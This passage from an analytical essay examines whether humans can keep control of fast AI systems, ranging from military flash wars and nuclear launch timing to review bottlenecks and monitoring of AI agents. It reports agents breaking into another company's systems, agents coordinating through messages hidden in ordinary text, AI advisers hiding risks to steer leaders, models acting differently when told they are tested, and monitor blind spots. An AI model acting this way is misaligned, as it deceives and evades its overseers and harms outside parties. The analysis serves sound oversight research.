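When both countries go fast, the payoff of 2 has to include the chance of a war that neither wanted. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre calls such a war a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010.

Suppose two navies give their patrol drones sensible rules. One navy's drones move to block any vessel that comes within five kilometres, and the other's jam the radar of any vessel that blocks them. The first navy's drones treat jamming as preparation for an attack and fire. A navigation error could lead to a sinking before an officer on either side had read the first alert, with every drone following its rules correctly, as the relays did in Ohio during the 2003 blackout.

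In a report for CNAS (2021), Scharre and Michael Horowitz discussed the wider danger that combat could outpace human control, which Chinese scholars have called a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans "hyperwar". Commanders might feel that competition forced them to hand decisions to machines, and then be unable to limit or end the fighting, even if speed had helped their side. NSCAI accepted much of this, warning that competition could favour weapons that react faster and leave less time for human oversight, and that faster warfare leaves less room to calm a crisis.

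Nobody has fought such a war, so the evidence comes partly from games with human players. RAND, an American research institute, published one in 2020 in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had large numbers of autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, describes the moves.

In a wargame, Japan and the United States held a naval exercise with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, partly to show resolve. China did not react. Its AI then directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. This baffled the American players, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine attacks and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down uncrewed ones. The allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths. China answered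 with a large missile attack, the allied fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but in the Sasakawa account, misunderstanding contributed at least as much. People rather than machines decided to sink the submarine. The Americans couldn't interpret a move chosen by a machine, and China's players seem to have treated attacks on uncrewed craft as low-risk.

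Both sides of the tempo debate can cite this game. The Japanese and American players kept more decisions with people and escalated less, but they lost the initiative to China, which delegated more and decided when to escalate. But China's victory came just before a likely attack on its carriers, so it isn't clear that speed would have left it better off. Other players might also have acted differently, and one game can't show how likely these outcomes are.

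### Petrov's alarm

The best-known case of a person distrusting a machine under time pressure involved a nuclear warning on the night of 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet centre that monitored early-warning satellites when the computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tension was high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner more than three weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

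Petrov had reasons to doubt the alarm that didn't depend on the computer. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so a report of five made no sense to him. He also knew the satellite system was new and didn't fully trust it, and ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had put the odds that the alarm was real at about even.

The odds of a real attack were probably much lower than that. Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm a year, and a real attack comes once in 100 years. Only about one alarm in 100 would then be real, however confident the computer was about each one. A rule that launched automatically on the computer's report would not have accounted for this. Neither would an officer trained only to confirm what the screen showed, like the Patriot crews in Iraq who trusted a false classification.

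Petrov may not have prevented a war on his own, since he could not have launched anything himself and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion from the radar. His case still shows that a few minutes can be enough for useful judgement if the person has independent information and feels free to disagree. But it is a single success, so we can't infer from it how often other officers would have done the same.

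### Launch decisions in minutes

A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. Satellites detect the launch within about a minute, and officers then assess the warning and contact the president, who alone can order a nuclear strike. To launch US land-based missiles before the attack destroys them, the president must give the order early enough for crews to act and the missiles to get clear.

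Suppose detecting and assessing an attack takes eight minutes, and sending the order and launching takes another ten. The president then has 12 minutes to decide if the incoming missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and none if it takes only 15. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to answer a blip on a radar screen.

The time budget is short because the United States wants to be able to launch its land-based missiles before they are destroyed, so the short deadline is partly a choice. The United States also has missiles on submarines at sea, which an attacker can't easily find. A president who is confident that these will survive can wait until warheads have landed, when there is no doubt that the attack is real. In the two-player example, submarines raise the victim's payoff. States that doubt whether their weapons would survive have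 the strongest reason to decide quickly or to automate the decision.

The oldest proposal is therefore to give up launching on warning and rely on weapons that can survive an attack. In 2013 the Obama administration told the Pentagon to reduce the role of launching under attack in its plans, but to keep the ability to do it. Another proposal, called de-alerting, would make missiles physically slower to launch, for example by storing their warheads separately. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older missiles off alert without a treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar steps within days.

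Critics answer that in a crisis, both sides might rush to put their missiles back on alert, and whichever finished first would be tempted to strike. Inspectors would also find it hard to confirm that every missile was off alert. These objections are serious if the weapons on alert are the only ones that matter, but weaker if each side keeps enough submarines at sea, because neither side would then gain much by finishing first.

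Even a partly automatic system can give people more time to decide. The Soviet Union built a system known as the Dead Hand, which could send launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), a few officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision. Since leaders knew that retaliation would follow even if they died, they had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But the officers would have had to decide with almost no information, and the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it couldn't deter an attack.

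NSCAI recommended using AI in early warning to combine readings from several sensors and weed out false detections. If this cut the assessment from eight minutes to five, the president would have three more minutes to decide. James Johnson, who studies nuclear strategy, argued in 2020 that even AI that only supports strategic decisions is destabilising, because it replaces human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. Both could be right, because AI that checks one sensor against another gives a president better evidence, but a hurried president may be tempted to accept a response that AI recommends.

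### Agreements to keep people in control

The US government said in its 2022 nuclear policy review that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended such a pledge in 2021, but worried that Chinese participants in unofficial talks were reluctant to match it. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had not made a similar pledge.

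Nobody can verify these promises, since inspectors would have to examine the most secret software each country owns. NSCAI argued that the promises could still help, because countries that trust each other not to automate have less reason to automate their own decisions. It called this a prisoner's dilemma, but its reasoning better fits the original version of the two-player example, in which a country does best to wait if it trusts the other to wait. In a true prisoner's dilemma, an unverifiable promise would change nothing. The nuclear case probably resembles the original version, because automating a launch order offers little advantage to a country whose submarines can retaliate anyway, and a false launch would be ruinous.

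Conventional weapons are harder to restrict, since speed can bring a real advantage and accidents do less damage. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. NSCAI opposed a ban because countries can't agree on a definition and can't check compliance, and because it expected Russia and China to ignore one. It suggested narrower rules, modelled on a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on avoiding incidents at sea. Countries could also build "escalation tripwires" into their systems, which would prevent machines from escalating a conflict in certain situations unless a person decided to. In the drone example, a rule that no vessel may fire in response to jamming alone would stop the chain of escalation.

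The newest step, the Shenzhen understanding of November 2026, extends the idea of human control beyond nuclear weapons to all significant military operations, at least in the American account. Neither it nor the Lima statement sets a minimum time for the human decision, so a president who approves a launch after three minutes with an AI's summary would satisfy both.

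## Does superhuman speed make real-time approval impossible?

A promise to keep people in control is worth little if AI becomes too fast for anyone to control. Three separate arguments lead to that conclusion:

- delay: the machine acts before a person can answer;
- volume: machines act too often for people to review every action;
- understanding: the reasons for a single action take a person too long to follow.

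The delay and volume arguments apply even to machines with no intelligence. No operator can approve a relay's decision in a tenth of a second, and Wiener's 1960 warning depended only on machines being fast. Fifty ordinary software agents can send more requests than three reviewers can read.

The understanding argument applies mostly when an AI is wiser than its reviewer. If the AI is merely faster, a competent person could have reached the same decision by the same steps. Following those steps should take no longer than working them out, and usually takes much less time. An accountant, for example, might spend an hour checking a tax return that took a day to prepare. A wiser AI might act for reasons that its reviewer would need months of study to follow, or could never follow.

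An AI that is no wiser than a person can still be hard to follow if it explains itself badly. Reid and colleagues warn that agents' messages to one another may drift until people can't read them. Developers can partly prevent this by requiring plain language, but that doesn't make a difficult decision easy. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly distinguish systems that nobody can explain from systems that companies build faster than anyone can check. They say the second kind goes unchecked because companies in a race choose not to allow time for checking.

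Speed doesn't create a deadline by itself. An AI that drafts a contract in two seconds can wait until Monday for a signature. Human approval is too slow only if something outside the AI requires an immediate answer, or if nobody has made the AI wait for approval.

### Speed without wisdom

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. Bostrom distinguishes it from a huge collection of lesser minds that together outperform people, and from a single mind that is at least as fast as ours and vastly smarter. He suggests that a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a person's could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. It would tend to work with digital objects, because physical ones would seem to move very slowly.

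At that speed, the 30 seconds a person needs to approve a request would be like a wait of three and a half days, and the system would do 27 years of one person's work every day. A person could still understand any piece of that work. If checking work took a person a hundredth as long as doing it, each day of the system's output would need 100 days of checking, so a single reviewer who checked everything could let it run only one day in 100. The system would lose most of its speed, but it would still do as much work as 100 people, which would make it extremely useful.

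A system that does 27 years of research a day might soon design one whose reasons people can't follow. Bostrom argued that each kind of superintelligence, including one that is merely fast, could in time create the others.

There is weak evidence that AI is starting to judge research better than people do. Ojha's *The Capitalist's Conscience* describes a test in which Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone somewhat off course and asked its models what to do next. A separate judge preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 51 per cent of the time for a November 2025 model and 64 per cent for an April 2026 model. The test favours the models because it used only moments when the researcher had gone off course. But if the result held more widely, reviewers who rejected every step they wouldn't have taken themselves would often make the research worse. They could still be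 valuable for stopping dangerous steps, but the test did not measure that.

### A ceiling on speed

Human review limits how much machines can speed up a whole job. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers in 1967, and engineers call it Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours, and people spend 50 of them on review. If machines did everything else instantly, the project would still take 50 hours, so it could be at most 20 times faster. If machines did the other 950 hours of work 50 times faster, that work would take 19 hours and the project would take 69, making it about 14.5 times faster.

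In general, let *h* be the share of the original time that goes on review, and *s* the factor by which machines speed up the rest. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

In the table, review stays at 50 hours while the machines improve. The last column gives the extra speed the company would gain by cutting review to 25 hours.

| Speed of the other work | Speed of the whole project | Share of time spent on review | Extra speed from halving review |
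|---|---|---|---|
| As before | As before | 5% | 3% |
| 10 times | 6.9 times | 34% | 21% |
| 50 times | 14.5 times | 72% | 57% |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 times | 98% | 96% |

Halving review time barely speeds up a project when people do all the work, but it almost doubles the project's speed when machines work 1,000 times faster than people. Raising the machines' speed from 50 to 1,000 times that of people makes the project only about a third faster. As machines get faster, cutting review therefore becomes the easiest way to speed up a project. A manager may order the cut, or reviewers may make it themselves by reading less carefully, as many already do with AI agents' requests.

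Even with every review at its full length, however, a ten-year programme running at the maximum of 14.5 times its original speed would take just over eight months. Few organisations would find that too slow unless a rival had dropped review altogether. A company can also run many projects at once so that its reviewers always have something to read. With enough reviewers, it can raise total output as far as it likes, though no single project finishes sooner.

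Human review of code has already become Anthropic's new bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer produced eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, according to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Someone who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would now need eight hours to read it as carefully.

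AI progress has sped up much less than code output, which has grown eightfold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the gain to AI. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

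Other slow steps limit research too, such as experiments that need scarce computing power. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about one of Anthropic's models, the AI safety group Redwood Research guesses that AI progress would only double if researchers could work about five times faster. In Amdahl's formula, that implies slow steps make up about 37 per cent of the original time, and even a 40-fold increase in researchers' speed would make progress only about 2.6 times faster. But Redwood expects a 40-fold increase to much more than double the pace of progress. If so, researchers must be able to rearrange their work to depend less on the slow steps. Companies can likewise rearrange their work to need less human review.

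### What people could read in 2026

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A monitoring program checked every action before the agent could carry it out, usually within seconds. It assessed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 700 a day. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means it did most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. All these figures come from Anthropic.

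A billion decisions a month shared among 30,000 agents is about one decision per agent every 80 seconds. A person could keep up with any one of these agents. But reading all billion decisions at 30 seconds each would take 8.3 million hours, or a month's work for about 47,000 people on 40-hour weeks. In this case, volume rather than superhuman speed makes it impossible for people to approve every action.

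In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That is about 60 per agent, but at 30 seconds each, one person would need about 583 hours, or almost 15 working weeks, to read them all. The three investigators worked at OpenAI over six days, so even at ten hours a day each, they would have had 180 hours, less than a third of the time needed.

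Recognising earlier warnings might have offered a better chance to stop the attack than reading faster during it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Like the voltage variations on the Spanish grid, the traffic would have given people much longer to act than the emergency did, if they had recognised it as a warning.

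### When AI reads first

AI can reduce what people have to read. Suppose a system goes through the 70,000 messages, picks out the 200 it rates most important and writes a summary. A person can read those 200 in 100 minutes and judge whether they support the summary, but can't tell from them what the system left out. Reading a random 300 of the remaining messages takes another two and a half hours and would probably reveal any common omission. Just over four hours of reading could therefore replace most of the 583 hours it would take to read everything. The sample would almost certainly miss a plan that appears in only three messages, so people depend on the system's selection to catch rare dangers.

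Anthropic does something similar. According to Mint, a second monitoring system examines what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which passes about 50 to people. That is a manageable number for each person to read, but it is much harder to know whether they are the right ones. A random check of 50 more transcripts would usually miss a problem that affects one in 1,000, so it would be better to test the system with planted problems, like the fake weapons that airports add to X-rays.

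Testing a monitor with planted problems would still not reveal the blind spots it shares with agents built on the same model. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents might coordinate through messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. Such messages could deceive human reviewers as well as AI monitors, so they aren't a reason to prefer human reviewers, but they limit how much either can learn from reading the text.

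AI monitors can at least keep pace with the volume, because a company that doubles its agents can also double its monitors. This takes computing power that could otherwise speed up research. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that, in a sample week in July, safety work of all kinds took about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and 12 per cent of the computing power used for research that AI carried out. Anthropic called the figures conservative, because when work advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work.

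### Events that keep their own pace

An AI that thinks quickly does not necessarily act quickly. Even an AI that could improve itself would need decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use, and it could not hold an election before the constitution allows. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* takes these examples from Anthropic's paper *When AI builds itself*. Spending a month on human review of a five-year drug trial's design before it starts would add less than 2 per cent to the total time.

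Events move too fast for people to approve each decision only when physical processes are that fast, as in a power grid failure, or when other actors are, as in an attack on a computer network. Superhuman AI doesn't change how quickly an earthquake strikes. It could shorten the time available to respond in a contest, but mainly because the other side has it too.

This reply is weaker for actions inside computers. A program can delete a database, publish a private file or send money in a fraction of a second, and a fast AI could do all of these thousands of times before anyone noticed. Only barriers that people build can slow such actions down, though few of the actions are urgent. A company that holds every large payment until someone approves it may annoy its suppliers, but it rarely loses anything it can't recover. Network defence is the main exception, because an intruder's program can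 do damage while the defender waits for approval.

### The slowdowns of 2026

People can also slow the machines, as AI companies did in 2026. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that the whole industry slow down.

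*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Amodei wanted companies to improve their models slowly enough for safety work to keep up, but did not propose halting training. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he said, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

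Anthropic's CEO proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, also endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would protect potential customers, but it would not have protected Hugging Face from agents that OpenAI was using internally.

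Anthropic then postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei's next essay. The article reports that Anthropic also bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop future models for 14 days, except on safety work. Amodei wants a law that makes this wait 60 to 90 days and lets a qualified agency extend it. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it keeps the cycle of AI building AI from speeding up out of control.

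A wait like this adds a fixed step to the cycle, so Amdahl's law applies here too. Even if AI could build a new model instantly, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year, a 90-day wait about four, and Anthropic's 14-day wait 26. But the wait doesn't limit how much better each generation can be, and older models can keep working on the next one during the wait.

The wait also has to be long enough for people to finish their checks. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies publish how long they take to build each system and how long they take to check it. Suppose checking takes 30 days. If a company builds a model every 90 days, its evaluators have time to spare, but if AI cuts the building time to 20 days, they fall ten days further behind with each model. With a 14-day wait, each new model could start work on its successor 16 days before the check ended. A 60-day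 wait would prevent this, provided the evaluators used the time to do the check.

Writing the waiting period into law before anyone needs it would also suit slow governments. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A legislature that took a year to respond to a dangerous model would be too late, but a fixed waiting period would apply to every new model without another vote.

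Many people reject the plan. Ghaffary reports that President Trump called fears about AI a hoax and rejected new rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, instead fears an overly powerful regulator and rules that established companies write to keep others out, in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers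 that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence, with safety standards that are still far too low.

None of these critics denies that a company can slow its own machines, but it may lose too much ground to competitors if it does. A public letter calling for ways to pace AI, reproduced by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, said that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. According to Clark's text, the world does not yet have the tools to slow the leading developers together. Anthropic itself said that a pause would need all the leading companies to take part and a credible way to show that they had, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was slowing down. Amodei calls his company's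 six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure, voluntary pauses can give people weeks to check a model, but probably not the year or two he hopes for.

### Impossible or only expensive?

The best argument that superhuman speed ends real-time approval rests on the volume of decisions and the pressure to drop review, not on any single deadline. One company's agents already take more actions than tens of thousands of people could read. As the machines improve, review holds them back more, and competitors gain by dropping it. People end up approving a small selection made by other AI systems, and they may understand less of that selection as the models become wiser. The approval rule can stay in force while the share of decisions it covers shrinks almost to nothing.

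The best argument that real-time approval remains possible is that people can make a fast AI wait wherever waiting is safe. Very few of its actions need a person's approval. If one in 100,000 of Anthropic's billion monthly decisions were serious enough to require it, such as releasing software to customers or giving an agent new powers, there would be 10,000 requests a month. At ten minutes each, fewer than ten full-time reviewers could handle them, while the other decisions ran at full speed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that people haven't necessarily lost control when AI's capabilities grow faster than the means of controlling them, because existing safeguards may be stronger than they need to be. They also warn that limited systems can be hard to control if there are enough of them.

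Real-time approval seems more feasible when an AI is faster than its reviewers but no wiser, as long as someone can identify the serious actions beforehand. If harmless-looking steps can add up to a serious result, people have to approve the result itself, for example before money or data leaves the company. This would not work when defending against a missile or a fast-spreading computer worm, because people can't make the attacker wait.

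Giving people more time may not be enough if the AI is much wiser than they are. People can sometimes approve an action without understanding the reasons for it, if they can test the result. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone explained how it works, and a drug designed by an AI could go through the same trials as any other. But nobody can run a trial of a decision that happens only once, such as whether to accept a peace offer that expires in two days. If the AI's reasons would take a month to understand, the person approving its advice can judge it only by the AI's past record. Approval would then amount to trusting the AI, unless people had already decided what they wanted from a peace deal and could judge the offer by that.

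## Can people set strategy while machines carry out tactics?

People can choose the aims, limits and resources while machines choose the actions, as when a machine judges a peace offer by aims that people set beforehand. Strategic decisions are usually fewer and slower than tactical ones, so machines would make most of the decisions that come too fast for human approval. People may also judge plans better than single actions, since Claude Code's users reject a far larger share of its plans.

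An operating envelope specifies which actions a machine may take. A strategic direction instead gives the machine a purpose and leaves more of its actions open. The machine can then adapt to unexpected events, but people will find its behavior harder to check.

### Orders that state a purpose

Armies have long divided work this way among people. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. According to the U.S. Army's 2012 doctrine, someone at the scene has to decide because opportunities and threats appear without warning. Suppose a captain is ordered to hold a bridge until noon so that a convoy can cross the river. If the bridge collapses at ten, the captain will know to look for a ford only if the commander mentioned the convoy.

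Separating strategy from tactics is hard to keep up even among people. The U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* quotes General Townsend as saying that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". Senior leaders thought years of mandatory training had left junior officers too little room to lead. The Army's *Mission Command* (2019) replaced the earlier doctrine partly to address these problems. It bases mission command on seven principles, including competence, trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative.

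Commanders can test a machine's competence and tell it the purpose of an order. Trust and shared understanding are harder to establish with a machine, because officers build them over years of training together, and a captain knows many limits that no order mentions. Drones running copies of one model would also all misread an order in the same way, whereas officers' mistakes vary.

Paul Scharre, who described the Patriot accidents, favours teams that combine a machine's speed with a person's judgement. He calls them centaurs, after teams of a chess player and a computer. In an attack, automation can take over operating the weapon while a person still judges whether the attack is morally right and can stop it if something fails. Scharre accepts that this breaks down when events move too fast for people to react or the communication link fails. The advantage of such teams may also be temporary,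 as in chess, where programs have improved so much that a human partner now adds little.

### Oversight outside the loop

Drexler (2019) applied a similar division to AI research in *Reframing Superintelligence*, in response to the worry that competition would push people out of the work because they slow it down. He argued that people delay research only when they participate by carrying out a step themselves, not when they guide it by setting objectives and assessing results, or monitor it for danger so that they can intervene.

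Applying Amdahl's law to human review assumes that the rest of the project must wait for it. People can instead guide and monitor the work while it continues, which need not add to the total time. But if they take two days to notice a problem and the machines finish a round of improvements every six hours, the machines will have built eight more rounds on top of it. People can discard those rounds if the rounds have affected nothing else, and Drexler argues that basic AI research, unlike applications, need not affect the outside world directly. In 2026, however, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a company can't assume that its research is isolated just because it hasn't released a product.

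Drexler made a related argument that the need for speed will push competing leaders to let machines control tactics, such as guiding missiles or trading shares. In strategy, he argued, quality matters more than speed. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders lose little by keeping the final choice. They can still act fast, because a strategy can include prompt responses. His example is American nuclear strategy, which people have revised over decades and which allows for a swift counterattack. The example also shows a limit of the argument, because a president would still have only minutes to decide whether to launch.

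### Small actions with large effects

Leaving strategy to people and tactics to machines assumes that people can tell beforehand which decisions are strategic. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval, killing its pilot. For the officers, it was a decision about one aircraft, but President Kennedy's advisers had planned to answer such an attack by bombing a missile site, though Kennedy held back.

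Tactical actions would have strategic consequences more often if machines carried them out, because machines act more often than people. If machines take 10,000 tactical actions a day and one in 100,000 has strategic consequences, then every ten days, on average, leaders will face a consequence they didn't choose.

Leaders can classify actions by their possible effects instead of their size. They could require a human decision for any action that would cross a border, cause the first death in a dispute or come near another country's nuclear forces. This helps a great deal, but only with effects that someone thought to list. The two sides' machines could still escalate a conflict by accident.

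### Reports written by machines

Leaders who set strategy need to know how it is going, and much of that information may come from the systems carrying it out. A system could steer their decisions without disobeying an order, by leaving out an option or understating a risk.

Drexler replies that developers can remove the incentive to mislead by changing what they reward. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if the leader adopts it, and the leader would accept a frank report half the time but a report that hides the risks 90 per cent of the time. If developers reward the system for results, the frank report earns 5 points on average and the misleading one earns 9, so the system learns to mislead. Developers could instead score advice by what would happen if the leader took it. Both reports would then earn 10 points, and hiding the risks would gain nothing.

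That removes a reason to deceive, but it doesn't give the system a reason to mention the risks, so developers would also have to reward accurate forecasts. Drexler also warned that competition may favour systems that give customers appealing advice over systems that give good advice.

Even honest advice from AI can reflect a narrow outlook. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated bargaining over Greenland in 3,604 games between language models, found that behaviour depended partly on where a model came from. It warns that a government that gets all its advisory systems from one maker ends up relying on a single geopolitical outlook. Two departments may then appear to agree only because they consulted the same model.

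### Choices that close between meetings

On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II thought France might stay out of the war and asked his army chief, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men, and the army went west. A general who had run the army's railway section later argued that the change had been possible. Either way, earlier decisions about timetables had left the Kaiser without a prepared alternative.

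Fast machines could shorten the time that choices stay open. If a board meets every Monday, an opportunity that lasts two days will close before the next meeting about five times in seven.

Drexler expects that surprises will rarely demand a fast and wholly new strategy, particularly if leaders have had excellent advice beforehand. If one does, a leader could quickly pick from a menu of good options, or could have already approved a strategy that allows great flexibility in an emergency. But choosing from a menu in seconds is as weak as any other hurried approval, and broad emergency flexibility hands the decision to the machine. A better remedy is to tell the machine which choices it must keep open. For example, a company that reviews its suppliers every three months could bar its AI purchasing agent from signing contracts longer than three months.

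### A strategy nobody chose

A series of small decisions can also change an organisation's strategy without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose a bank's AI agent moves 0.2 per cent of the bank's total lending from small firms to property each week, because property loans have recently done slightly better. No single week's change looks important, but after two years about 21 per cent of the bank's lending has moved to property.

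*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this concern to whole societies. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills more of these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people. Companies that need few workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and governments that collect little tax from wages have less reason to listen to wage earners, so a loss of influence in one area leads to losses in others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose influence this way even if no AI seeks power or disobeys an instruction.

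One answer is that AI systems loyal to their users would warn them. A warning is enough for the bank, whose directors can set a limit on property lending. It is less useful when each company knows where the trend leads but would lose customers by being the only one to stop. Nobody has the authority to set strategy for all of them, so they would need a law or an agreement among themselves to change course.

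### Language models in simulated crises

Some leaders may be tempted to let AI choose the strategy too. Researchers have tested how language models make such choices by putting them in charge of imaginary countries.

In an early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models act for countries that could trade, negotiate, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones.

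In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action from a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of games, at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use. That figure may overstate actual use, because some of the higher levels are only threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once by choice and twice because the simulation randomly escalated a move to mimic an accident. None of the roughly 650 choices was a concession.

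Seven scenarios set the stakes, and some of them had a deadline. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in those.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median highest move, on a scale up to 1,000 | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it reached the tactical nuclear level | 17% | 100% |

Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. If they explain much of it, the result is worrying, because leaders are most tempted to hand over a decision when time is short.

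The rules also favoured escalation. The side with the more aggressive move generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a side that conceded lost ground unless its opponent conceded as much. Some instructions told a model that its opportunity might not come again. The games therefore show how models play when the rules reward escalation, which may differ from how they would advise a real government.

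Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, giving eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collecting about 380,000 answers. In its answers on escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time but threatened to use them 8 to 22 per cent of the time.

Payne's result differs partly because he counted games instead of answers. Each game had about 31 moves across both sides. If every move had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear, 47 per cent of games would include at least one nuclear move. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the rules, the opponents' moves and the models.

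The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models picked a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in policy. The most consistent model, Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often.

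Small changes in wording, or in the language a model reasons in, can also change its advice about war. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3 and lowered every model's score. The chance of success had been the most important factor for 17 models, but with the extra sentence, civilian victims mattered most for 12. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues had models advise a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate, and some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

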